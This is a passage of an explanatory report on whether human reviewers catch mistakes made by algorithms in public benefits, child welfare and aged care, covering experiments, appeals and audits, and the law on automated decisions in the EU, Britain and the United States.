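One group of researchers ran the same experiment on two tasks, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. The results depended heavily on the person's own skill.

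| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an agency most needs reviewers who could decide cases well without the software, and it may run short of them once nobody practises doing so.

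Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, the family that includes chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so it may not have grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

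The averages in both reviews combine very different tasks, and they are weak evidence of how well a reviewer does when they know something the algorithm does not. They also don't measure respect or responsibility, which are reasons for human review that don't depend on accuracy.

### Can reviewers stop discrimination?

Lawmakers often expect a reviewer to notice when an algorithm treats one group worse than another. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants chose whom to hire or lend to after seeing a recommendation. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from an ordinary AI that discriminated.

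The participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the ordinary one. Their oversight did not prevent the ordinary AI's discrimination, whereas the fair AI reduced bias by gender, though not by nationality. In its account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. However, each participant saw only a few cases, and a pattern of discrimination may be visible only across hundreds of decisions.

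Reviewers can also add their own bias through selective adherence, which means accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In one set of experiments, participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But in a study of 904 people, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The same researchers did not find this pattern when they later tested 1,345 civil servants, soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful, but it is unclear whether that would last.

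*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compares judges' overrides in real American bail cases with the algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. In the table of invented reviewers, random changes produced the worst result. But according to the working-paper version, the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A few reviewers may therefore be worth keeping even when the average reviewer does worse than the algorithm, if an agency can identify them.

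The rate at which reviewers agree with an algorithm does not show whether they catch its mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges given one risk assessment followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. That could be too often or not often enough, depending on which recommendations they rejected.

Agreement may not even show that a judge found the advice convincing. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they can share it with the algorithm. Harmer's manager would have a similar incentive, which training in automation bias would not change. If the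 software recommends six hours, approving six is safe, but a manager who awards twelve has to defend the decision alone.

### When child-welfare staff resisted wrong scores

The most direct way to test whether officials catch mistakes would be to show them scores that are deliberately too high for some people and too low for others. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that this would be unethical, because it would knowingly harm some of those people. In Allegheny County, a software fault accidentally showed officials incorrect scores of this kind.

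The county that later introduced the housing assessment began scoring calls to its child-abuse hotline in August 2016. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will be taken into care or be the subject of another call. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator. Above a certain level of risk, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to refuse it. For months the software misread some of the county's records, often recording a zero where a family had a history, so workers saw some wrong scores.

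De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls from before and after the launch and compared them with what workers had done. Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose true score was higher, against about 30 per cent of the others. Those extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

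Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels, but also many correct ones. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear sign that workers had spotted overestimates.

Workers still did better than Green's argument would suggest, and Green mentions the case as an exception. But the fault was unusually easy to catch, because workers had heard the call and could look up the correct history in the county's database. They might have done worse with a score that was wrong because nobody had recorded the relevant fact.

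A randomised trial provides stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied an American child protection agency where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports in the trial, the team could look at an algorithm's score for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Teams chose whether to look at the score and which families to investigate. They consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

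Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records and found that children in the group with the algorithm had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups. The teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring families, so they were not simply following the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score freed them from searching old files and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family. The score also seems to have reduced investigations of Black children with low scores.

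The trial shows that an algorithm can improve the decisions of experienced staff, but it does not show directly whether staff improve the algorithm's decisions. Testing that would have required a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which the law and practical obstacles ruled out. The researchers instead estimated what the algorithm would have decided, and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, but it is the best evidence against Green's pessimism because it is based on real decisions by hundreds of staff, judged by their effect on children's health.

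### The conditions in which review worked

Both groups of child-welfare workers knew what the caller had just said, while the algorithm's score came from past records. In Michigan, by contrast, investigators who repeated the computer's wage averages also repeated its mistakes. An official who sees only the algorithm's inputs and output can at best redo the calculation. Harmer's nurse would be a more useful reviewer than the manager because the nurse has met the daughter.

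Reviewers also need time, though not always much. The child protection teams had only minutes for each family, but they had divided up the work of looking things up. A trial in Colorado suggests that ordinary working conditions can hold good staff back. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight officials wrote questions to claimants and employers in old unemployment cases, with a language model's help in some weeks but not others. The model was small because the data had to stay on the state's own system. It saved four seconds on average and made no clear difference to quality.

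Quality assurance staff also compared the questions that officials wrote unaided in the trial with those that other officials had sent when the claims were new. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the trial version in 56 per cent of comparisons and the original in 26 per cent. The officials in the trial had no backlog to clear, but they may also have been more skilled than average or have taken more care because somebody was watching. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from having more time.

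AI can save reviewers time if it helps them check the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give against someone who has not responded. An assistant that cited the evidence raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, to about 94 per cent, and cut their time by more than a quarter. Reviewers can verify a cited page more easily than a score. The evidence on explanations of how an algorithm works is more mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from such explanations in 2024, but in their 2026 update they found an association with larger gains over people working alone.

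Workers' authority to reject the algorithm's output mattered in both child-welfare studies. They could reject the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval to reject certain labels, and they followed most of the wrong ones. The approval step may also have kept workers from rejecting some correct labels. An agency that wants such a step could also require it for agreeing with the algorithm in doubtful cases, so that agreement is not always the easier choice.

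The evidence on feedback is thinner. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when the algorithm was explained to them. Reviewers of benefit claims may learn even less from experience, because they rarely hear what happened to the people they refused. An agency could, for example, send each reviewer a monthly sample of past refusals with any later hospital admissions or successful appeals. Neither child-welfare study varied how much feedback staff received, so it is unclear how much this would help.

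A reviewer who adds mistakes when checking every case can reduce them when checking only selected cases. The overconfident reviewer in the table raised the number of mistakes from 100 to 140 by checking all 1,000 applications. Suppose the agency sends that reviewer only 200 doubtful applications, which include 60 of the 100 mistakes. If the reviewer corrects wrong decisions and spoils right ones at the same rates as before, 30 mistakes are corrected and 14 are added, so the total falls to 84.

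It is hard to know which cases are doubtful. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. But it cautions that the scores used to sort cases in its own experiment were not a proven measure of the model's confidence. A system can also be confident and wrong, and the other 40 mistakes in the example never reach a person. Harmer's placement in the wrong queue would probably be among them, because the software would detect nothing unusual on her form. The nurse would therefore have to be able to send her case for review.

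## What do appeals and audits reveal about wrong decisions?

Some mistakes that reviewers miss emerge only after the decision, when applicants appeal or auditors examine many decisions together. Appeals can correct individual decisions, but they are a poor guide to how many other decisions are wrong.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications for home care. Two per cent of those applicants (200) appeal, and 60 per cent of the appeals (120) succeed. The agency now knows that 120 refusals, or 1.2 per cent, were wrong. Neither that figure nor the 60 per cent success rate shows how many refusals were wrong overall, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,800. Those might all be right or all be wrong, so the appeals are consistent with any error rate from 1.2 to 99.2 per cent.

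A random sample gives a much better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. Suppose officials pick 400 of the 10,000 refusals at random, decide them afresh and find 40 of them (10 per cent) wrong. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found wrong and *n* is the sample size. Here it is about three percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 per cent. That means 700 to 1,300 wrong refusals, of which appeals found 120. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of refusals, so 400 cases would give almost as precise an estimate for a million decisions.

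The margin of error covers only sampling error, but the officials who re-decide the cases also make mistakes. If they notice 90 per cent of the wrong refusals but also object to 5 per cent of the right ones, a finding that 10 per cent of refusals were wrong corresponds to a true rate of about 6 per cent.

### Review requests in Australian aged care

Australia's home-care programme has appeal figures but no such sample. According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, people made 989 requests for review between November 2025, when the assessment tool became mandatory, and early June 2026. That is about ten times the monthly rate under the old system, which received 170 requests in the whole of 2024–25.

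An increase in assessments explains part of the rise. In HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, puts the number of assessments between November and 24 March at more than 180,000. The department completed more than 200,000 with the tool in 2024–25. Even if those were all of that year's assessments, the monthly number would have little more than doubled.

Rae said the tool was "doing a good job" and pointed out that only about 800 people, less than half a per cent, had asked for a review by then. Like the 2 per cent in the invented example, that figure is the share of people who asked, and it would be the same whether the tool was wrong about 1 per cent of applicants or 20 per cent.

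By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision changed | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

The department considered whether the original decision was right in 224 of these requests, and it changed the decision in 59 per cent of them. Another 65 requests have no stated outcome, so the true share could be as low as 46 per cent, if the department affirmed all of those decisions, or as high as 68 per cent, if it changed them all.

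The Medical Republic reports that officials had earlier told senators that 181 reviews were complete and 24 people had received a different decision, which is 13 per cent. The 181 included every finalised request, so the comparable figure for June is 22 per cent, not 59. Between the two counts, the department changed 108 of 425 decisions, or 25 per cent. Reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions, or they may have dealt first with the requests that had no standing and left the stronger cases until later.

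New requests also slowed. About 40 a week arrived up to 24 March, and about 19 a week after that. This could mean that decisions had improved, or that people had heard how long reviews took. The Nationals' *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a press release from an opposition party, says that only two of the first 414 requests had been resolved by 23 January.

The withdrawn requests are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because the agency offered a new assessment, in which case the figures leave out a correction. Others may have given up on challenging a wrong denial, which the figures would also leave out. The department could distinguish these cases by recording why each person withdrew.

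A decision upheld on review may still be a bad one. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily that discusses aged care and disability support together, a reviewer or tribunal can only order another assessment by the system. If that is true of aged care, Ruth Harmer would lose her review, and the department would count the decision in her case as affirmed.

### Reversals of decisions made by people

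Decisions that people make or review can also fail on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, and many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. Insurers use software to process these requests, but Medicare's rules require a doctor or another qualified professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 per cent of those.

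Multiplying the two rates shows that at least about 10 per cent of all refusals did not stand. That minimum is eight times as high as in the invented example, mostly because people appealed six times as often. Some of the original refusals were probably reasonable given the information the insurer had, since doctors often send records with an appeal that were missing the first time.

In Britain, officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide claims for the Personal Independence Payment, usually with a report from a health professional. A refused claimant must ask the department to reconsider before going to an independent tribunal. Claimants won roughly two-thirds or more of tribunal hearings in the late 2010s and early 2020s, according to official statistics. The department has often attributed its losses to new evidence, especially what claimants tell the panel in person.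 A hearing can therefore bring out facts that a second official reading the same file would miss.

*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, states that the department was not making solely automated decisions at the time. It also found no apparent process for learning why tribunals so often overturned decisions, or for changing practice as a result. Without such a process, officials can keep making the same mistake even after tribunals have corrected it in thousands of cases.

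Reversal rates can't be used to rank these systems by accuracy because they depend on who appeals and what the reviewer may consider. A ban on new evidence, such as South Africa's, can push the rate close to zero even if many of the original decisions were wrong.

### Who does not appeal?

Michigan provides the clearest evidence that people do not always appeal wrong decisions. When its unemployment agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70 per cent of them.

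Challenges are much more common in Australia's nursing homes, where a different tool sets the funding for each resident, than in home care. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Residential Aged Care Funding Assessments Dashboard* (2026) reports that assessors completed about 645,000 initial assessments and reclassifications, and nearly 58,000 reconsiderations, from October 2022 to July 2026. That is about nine reconsiderations for every 100 assessments, compared with fewer than one review request for every 200 in home care. Much of the difference may be because nursing homes receive the money and have staff who regularly deal with classifications. At the nursing-home rate, home-care applicants would have made 16,000 review requests instead of the 800 that Rae was explaining.

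An older person at home often has none of those advantages. The Inspector-General of Aged Care says formal complaints are a burden for people who are vulnerable, have lived through trauma or institutional care, or lack the confidence and support to complain. For some, the process may recreate the imbalance of power that harmed them before. She is writing about complaints to the aged-care regulator, but a request for review probably poses many of the same obstacles.

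Applicants also have to realise that something is wrong. The Inspector-General cites a survey of retirement village residents that received 2,451 responses and found widespread confusion about support levels, eligibility and costs. Someone assessed at level 3 who does not know what level 4 provides has little reason to question the decision.

The deadline makes this harder. Applicants have 28 days to ask for a review, but the median time between applying and receiving ongoing services is 347 days. Many people will therefore find out only months after the deadline that their funding does not cover the care they need. They can ask for a new assessment, but a new assessment won't appear in the review figures. Even someone who requests a review in time may wait up to 90 days for the result.

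The people most likely to get a wrong decision may also be the least likely to appeal. The Inspector-General argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability at the start of its calculation. A person with dementia who can physically shower may count as independent even though showering unsupervised is unsafe for them. Dementia also makes it hard to read a decision letter and write a reply.

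Successful appeals can mislead an agency about where its faults are. Suppose it wrongly denies 50 of 1,000 applicants who have a relative to help them, and 200 of 1,000 who have dementia and live alone. If half of those wrongly denied in the first group appeal and win, but only one in 20 in the second group do, the agency will see 25 successful appeals from the first group and ten from the second. An official who used successful appeals to look for problems would start with the group that the agency treated better.

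Appeals rarely reveal wrong awards, because few people challenge a decision that gives them too much. People in a queue also usually don't learn that someone has passed them, as with the kidney patients whose hospitals skipped them.

### Checking the software against the law

Audits can begin without a complaint. One kind compares software with the law it is supposed to apply. The auditor lists the law's conditions, finds the step in the program that carries out each one, and runs test cases.

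Australia's compliance system for job seekers had a fault that this kind of check can find. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people must complete set activities to keep their income support. A 2022 law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system to match, and that it wrongly stopped payments for more than two years. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the system cancelled the benefits of 1,009 people, in a scheme that covers about 740,000.

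A random sample of 400 people from that scheme would more likely than not have contained none of the 1,009. A lawyer and a programmer who compared the new law with the software could have found the missing step in the week the law took effect. But they would not have known how many of the 1,009 an official would have spared, because the law required a judgment nobody had made.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) made seven recommendations. One was that agencies look for automation errors and correct them quickly, without waiting for complaints. Both agencies responsible for the scheme accepted all seven recommendations.

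However, this kind of audit doesn't test whether the law is sound. If the Rules put too much weight on physical ability, Australia's home-care algorithm could pass with no errors and still give a person with dementia too little help.

### Comparing groups

Another kind of audit tests whether an algorithm treats some groups worse than others. The auditor may compare how often the software selects people from each group, or how often it selects them wrongly. Comparing wrongful selections is more informative but requires knowing which selections were wrong. Agencies usually learn this only by investigating the people selected, so they know much less about the people the software did not select.

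DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan that supports a claimant until the first payment. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal fairness analysis from that February had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said this raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because an official always made the final decision. That is weak reassurance, given experiments like the European Commission's, in which human oversight did not prevent an AI's discrimination. The analysis also did not test for disparities by race, sex or religion.

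Amsterdam tested its system more thoroughly. The city built Smart Check to score welfare applications and select some for investigation, hoping to replace a process that relied on caseworkers' judgment. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Developers then changed the weight given to different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank.

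The city then tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023. The bias now went the other way, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Amsterdam tested its model carefully on old data, but the test did not predict how the model would treat new applicants. A live trial was therefore worth running, and the city could end it before using the model on everyone's applications. Allegheny County's pre-launch audit of its housing model had a similar limit.

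The results of group tests also depend on which groups the auditor thinks to compare. An agency that compares men with women and citizens with migrants will not notice that its tool fails people with poor eyesight unless it has recorded who has poor eyesight and someone checks how the tool treats them.

### Deciding cases again

Deciding a sample of cases again is the most direct way to measure wrong decisions, but nobody outside Australia's health department had done this for the home-care tool before it went live. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that an external organisation examined the algorithm's training data, but no outside expert audited its results. Senator David Pocock told officials they should have given a set of results to independent clinicians.

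In reply, the department's secretary, Blair Comley, pointed to the assessments from the design phase and to the department's own clinicians. He said public policy was moving from evaluating only the final product towards checking each step. He found it "quite difficult to say" whether the final algorithm was 97 per cent the same as the one tested.

Checking each step can catch faults while they are easy to fix, but it does not produce an error rate for the finished algorithm. A small change to one weight may affect few people or many, depending on how many are close to a threshold. In Harmer's programme, taking one point off everyone's score would change nothing for a person with 18 points, but would halve the care of everyone with exactly 20.

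Clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that the algorithm builds on scores from experts, who read people's answers and estimated how much support each person would need. The article calls this a second-best option. If new experts read the same answers and agreed with the algorithm, that might show only that both groups of experts think alike.

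### Following people afterwards

Auditors can overcome that problem by finding out what happened to people. In Los Angeles, researchers did this by comparing homeless people's survey scores with later records of jail and death.

The comparison is harder when the people with high scores received help. If twelve hours of care keep a frail person out of hospital, the high score will look like a false alarm. One solution is for Harmer's agency to compare people just below a threshold, who scored 18 or 19 and received six hours, with people just above it, who scored 20 or 21 and received twelve. Their needs should be similar, so if far more of those with six hours went into hospital, the extra care probably prevented admissions and the threshold may be too high. The agency would need enough people close to the threshold, and it would have to check that nurses were not choosing answers to get people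 they favoured over it.

Tracking people over time can also reveal losses that the score did not cause. HelloCare describes Graham, a man with motor neurone disease whose weekly care fell from 14 hours to 9.5. Rae said that people's budgets cannot fall, and the interviewer replied that the same budget now buys less because prices have risen. If higher prices explain Graham's loss, an auditor who rechecked his funding level would find no mistake, even though he had lost about a third of his care.

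Agencies often lack the records for such a study. The Inspector-General cites a recent national audit office report on Australia's entry-level home support programme, which serves more than 860,000 people. The audit office found that the department had not comprehensively evaluated the programme since it began in 2015 and had no method for measuring unmet demand.

### The single unusual case

Pocock also told senators about an older man in his electorate with a severe visual impairment. He could get to the toilet because he knew the layout of his house, but he could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and assigned him level 2. Pocock said any experienced clinician could see he needed level 4. The man's daughter moved in and was using up her long-service leave while he waited for a reassessment.

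Most audits would miss him, because the software may have followed the Rules exactly and few auditors would test his group separately. If one applicant in 1,000 is in his position, a random sample of 400 has only a 33 per cent chance of including anyone like him. A follow-up study might even count him as a success, because his daughter is keeping him safe and nobody records the burden on her. The assessor who visited him was better placed to notice the problem than any auditor.

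One complaint can still lead to a wider check. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* describes a complaint from Mr D about how the Department of Home Affairs had handled his family's visas. Based on the case, the Ombudsman recommended that the department review its safeguards for automated decisions, and urged all agencies to check an automated output when there is a serious question about it. Complaints about motor neurone disease also had a wider effect. Liao reports that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority assessment pathway for everyone with the disease.

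### Finding the people already harmed

An audit can estimate how many decisions are wrong without identifying most of the people affected. In the hypothetical sample of 400 denials, officials found 40 that were wrong and can correct them. If the error rate is the same among the other 9,600, about 960 more people are still wrongly denied care, and the agency does not know who they are.

The agency can use the sample to narrow its search for mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 400 people had dementia and 30 of the 40 mistakes were among them. About 1,250 of the 10,000 refusals, or an eighth, would then involve dementia. If the agency decided all of those cases again, it would find roughly 750 wrong refusals, about three-quarters of all its mistakes.

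The opposition's bill in Australia would restore the override and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got their case wrong. This would help people who missed the 28-day deadline, but they would still have to know about the right and ask. A person with dementia who never requested a review is unlikely to request a reassessment either. Parliament could instead require the department to find and contact the people most likely to have been affected.

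## When does the law require human review?

Laws on automated decisions, such as Australia's proposed right to reassessment, mostly help people who ask for help. A law can require an official to take part in a decision before it is made, require an official to review it afterwards if the applicant asks, or require only reasons and an appeal. As of December 2026, European Union law comes closest to the first approach, while British law relies mainly on the second and the US Constitution on the third. None of them requires an official to examine every decision about who gets a public resource.

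Suppose that in December 2026 a housing agency refuses an applicant, Maria Lund, a subsidised flat. The agency's software rejected her because a database still shows wages from a job she lost in June, and an official signed the refusal without opening her file. Her rights depend on where she lives and, in some places, on whether the official's signature counts as human review.

### The European ban and its exceptions

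Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right.

The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases the person can always obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on the third exception. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 doesn't require human intervention to be one of them, although the GDPR's non-binding preamble says it should be.

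Each country can therefore decide how far to automate. Germany's administrative procedure law allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. Ruth Harmer's points form might pass that test, because a score of 18 fixes the result, but a rule that grants "enough care to live safely at home" would not, because someone has to judge how much care is enough.

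The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a loophole that the Court of Justice partly closed in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, the only party able to explain the score.

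If Lund's agency bought a score from a company and nearly always followed it, the official's signature might therefore make no difference. The ruling is less certain to cover software the agency runs itself, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. The Court also didn't say how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public employment service that planned to score jobseekers' prospects and let advisers decide what support each jobseeker got. It held that the score could be an automated decision if it largely determined what the adviser did, and sent the case back to a lower court.

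### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than single decisions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text with the changes marked. Under that text, AI is high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including housing assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, police and firefighters are also high-risk.

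Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only for some biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. Requiring someone to approve every result could cause deaths in emergency dispatch.

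Almost none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. It kept the deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities to make systems already in use comply. An agency that installs housing software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design would have almost three years to comply.

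The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The omnibus didn't amend this right, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so Lund probably can't use it yet. She may have a similar right under the GDPR. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

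Two smaller changes in the omnibus affect reviewers and auditors. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure it was sufficient. They may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias in more circumstances than before, under strict conditions. That could help an agency that has never tested its system for racial disparities because it lacked a legal basis for using the data.

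Simple points systems may fall outside the AI Act. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. The omnibus lists "expert systems" among types of AI, so some rule-based software will count, but an agency could reasonably argue that adding up Harmer's points is not AI. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, whether or not it counts as AI.

### Britain's looser rule

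The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make solely automated decisions with significant effects for most purposes, if it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get human intervention.

Stricter limits still apply to automated decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Harmer's form asks about memory loss and walking, so a British council that automated the decision would face these limits. They might not apply to Lund's application if it concerned only her income.

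The change affected benefits agencies less than private companies. The Social Security Act 1998 had already let a computer make benefit decisions on a minister's behalf. Data protection law also allowed automated decisions that a statute authorised, as long as the agency told the person that the decision was automated and reconsidered it on request.

### Hearings in the United States

In American constitutional law, it makes little difference whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and that an impartial decision-maker must give reasons based on the evidence. In later cases, courts have weighed the value of extra procedure against the burden on the government, so a hearing doesn't always have to come before benefits stop. In 2016 a federal court ruled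 that Idaho's formula for setting disability-care budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

The Constitution most clearly protects people who already receive a benefit, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far it protects applicants. Lund would do better to rely on federal housing rules. If she had applied for a rent voucher, the local housing agency would have to give reasons for refusing her and offer an informal review. The reviewer could not be the official who made or approved the decision, or that official's subordinate.

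An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including decisions on housing and government services. It gave federal agencies a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for these "high-impact" systems. Agencies must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. A system can fall under these rules even when a person oversees its decisions. But agencies can waive the requirements, and the memorandum dropped a 2024 rule that let people opt for a human alternative where practicable. It also doesn't bind the state and local agencies that run most housing programmes.

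### Colorado's law and the lawsuit against it

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, went much further. It required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued the state. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026.

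The state repealed the law the next month and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new Act drops the discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit, which makes many of xAI's claims moot. It keeps provisions on notice, data correction and human review, and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) reports that the April order covers the 2024 law and any legislation amending it until the attorney general finishes making rules and the court rules in xAI's case.

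Under the new Act, an organisation must tell people that it uses automated technology in a significant decision. If the technology "materially influences" a refusal, the organisation has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person can then request the data, correct mistakes and ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase has no obvious meaning for a public agency, which is not a business.

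The Act covers public benefits, and it applies to much more software than the 2024 law seemed to. Legislative staff had assumed that the 2024 law would not cover most of the state's eligibility systems, because those systems follow legal requirements "programmed by humans into a defined algorithm". The Act's definition includes any technology that uses personal data and computation to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that helps make a decision. This would probably include Harmer's points.

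The Act might still not cover some of the systems that did the most harm elsewhere. It exempts certain fraud-prevention technology, which could include a system like Michigan's. It also exempts most decisions by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. These include state Medicaid programmes, so the Act would probably not have helped people in Arkansas whose home-care hours fell.

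### What could Lund demand?

| Where Lund applied | Main rights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Correction of the wage record. If the refusal was solely automated, the safeguards in the law that authorised it, or a challenge if no law did | The agency may argue that the signature took the refusal outside Article 22 |
| England | Correction, and a review under housing law. If the refusal was solely automated, also a chance to respond and human intervention | The signature may remove the extra rights |
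| United States, applying for a rent voucher | Reasons and an informal review by someone else | The reviewer may trust the same database |
| Colorado, if the refusal came in January 2027 | An account of the software's role, correction, and meaningful human review | Only the attorney general can enforce the Act |

Correction may be more useful to Lund than human review, because her problem is an out-of-date record. In the EU and Britain she can demand correction even if an official decided her case carefully. But correcting the record doesn't always oblige the agency to reconsider the refusal, so she should ask for human review as well. Harmer would gain nothing from correction, since all her answers were true.

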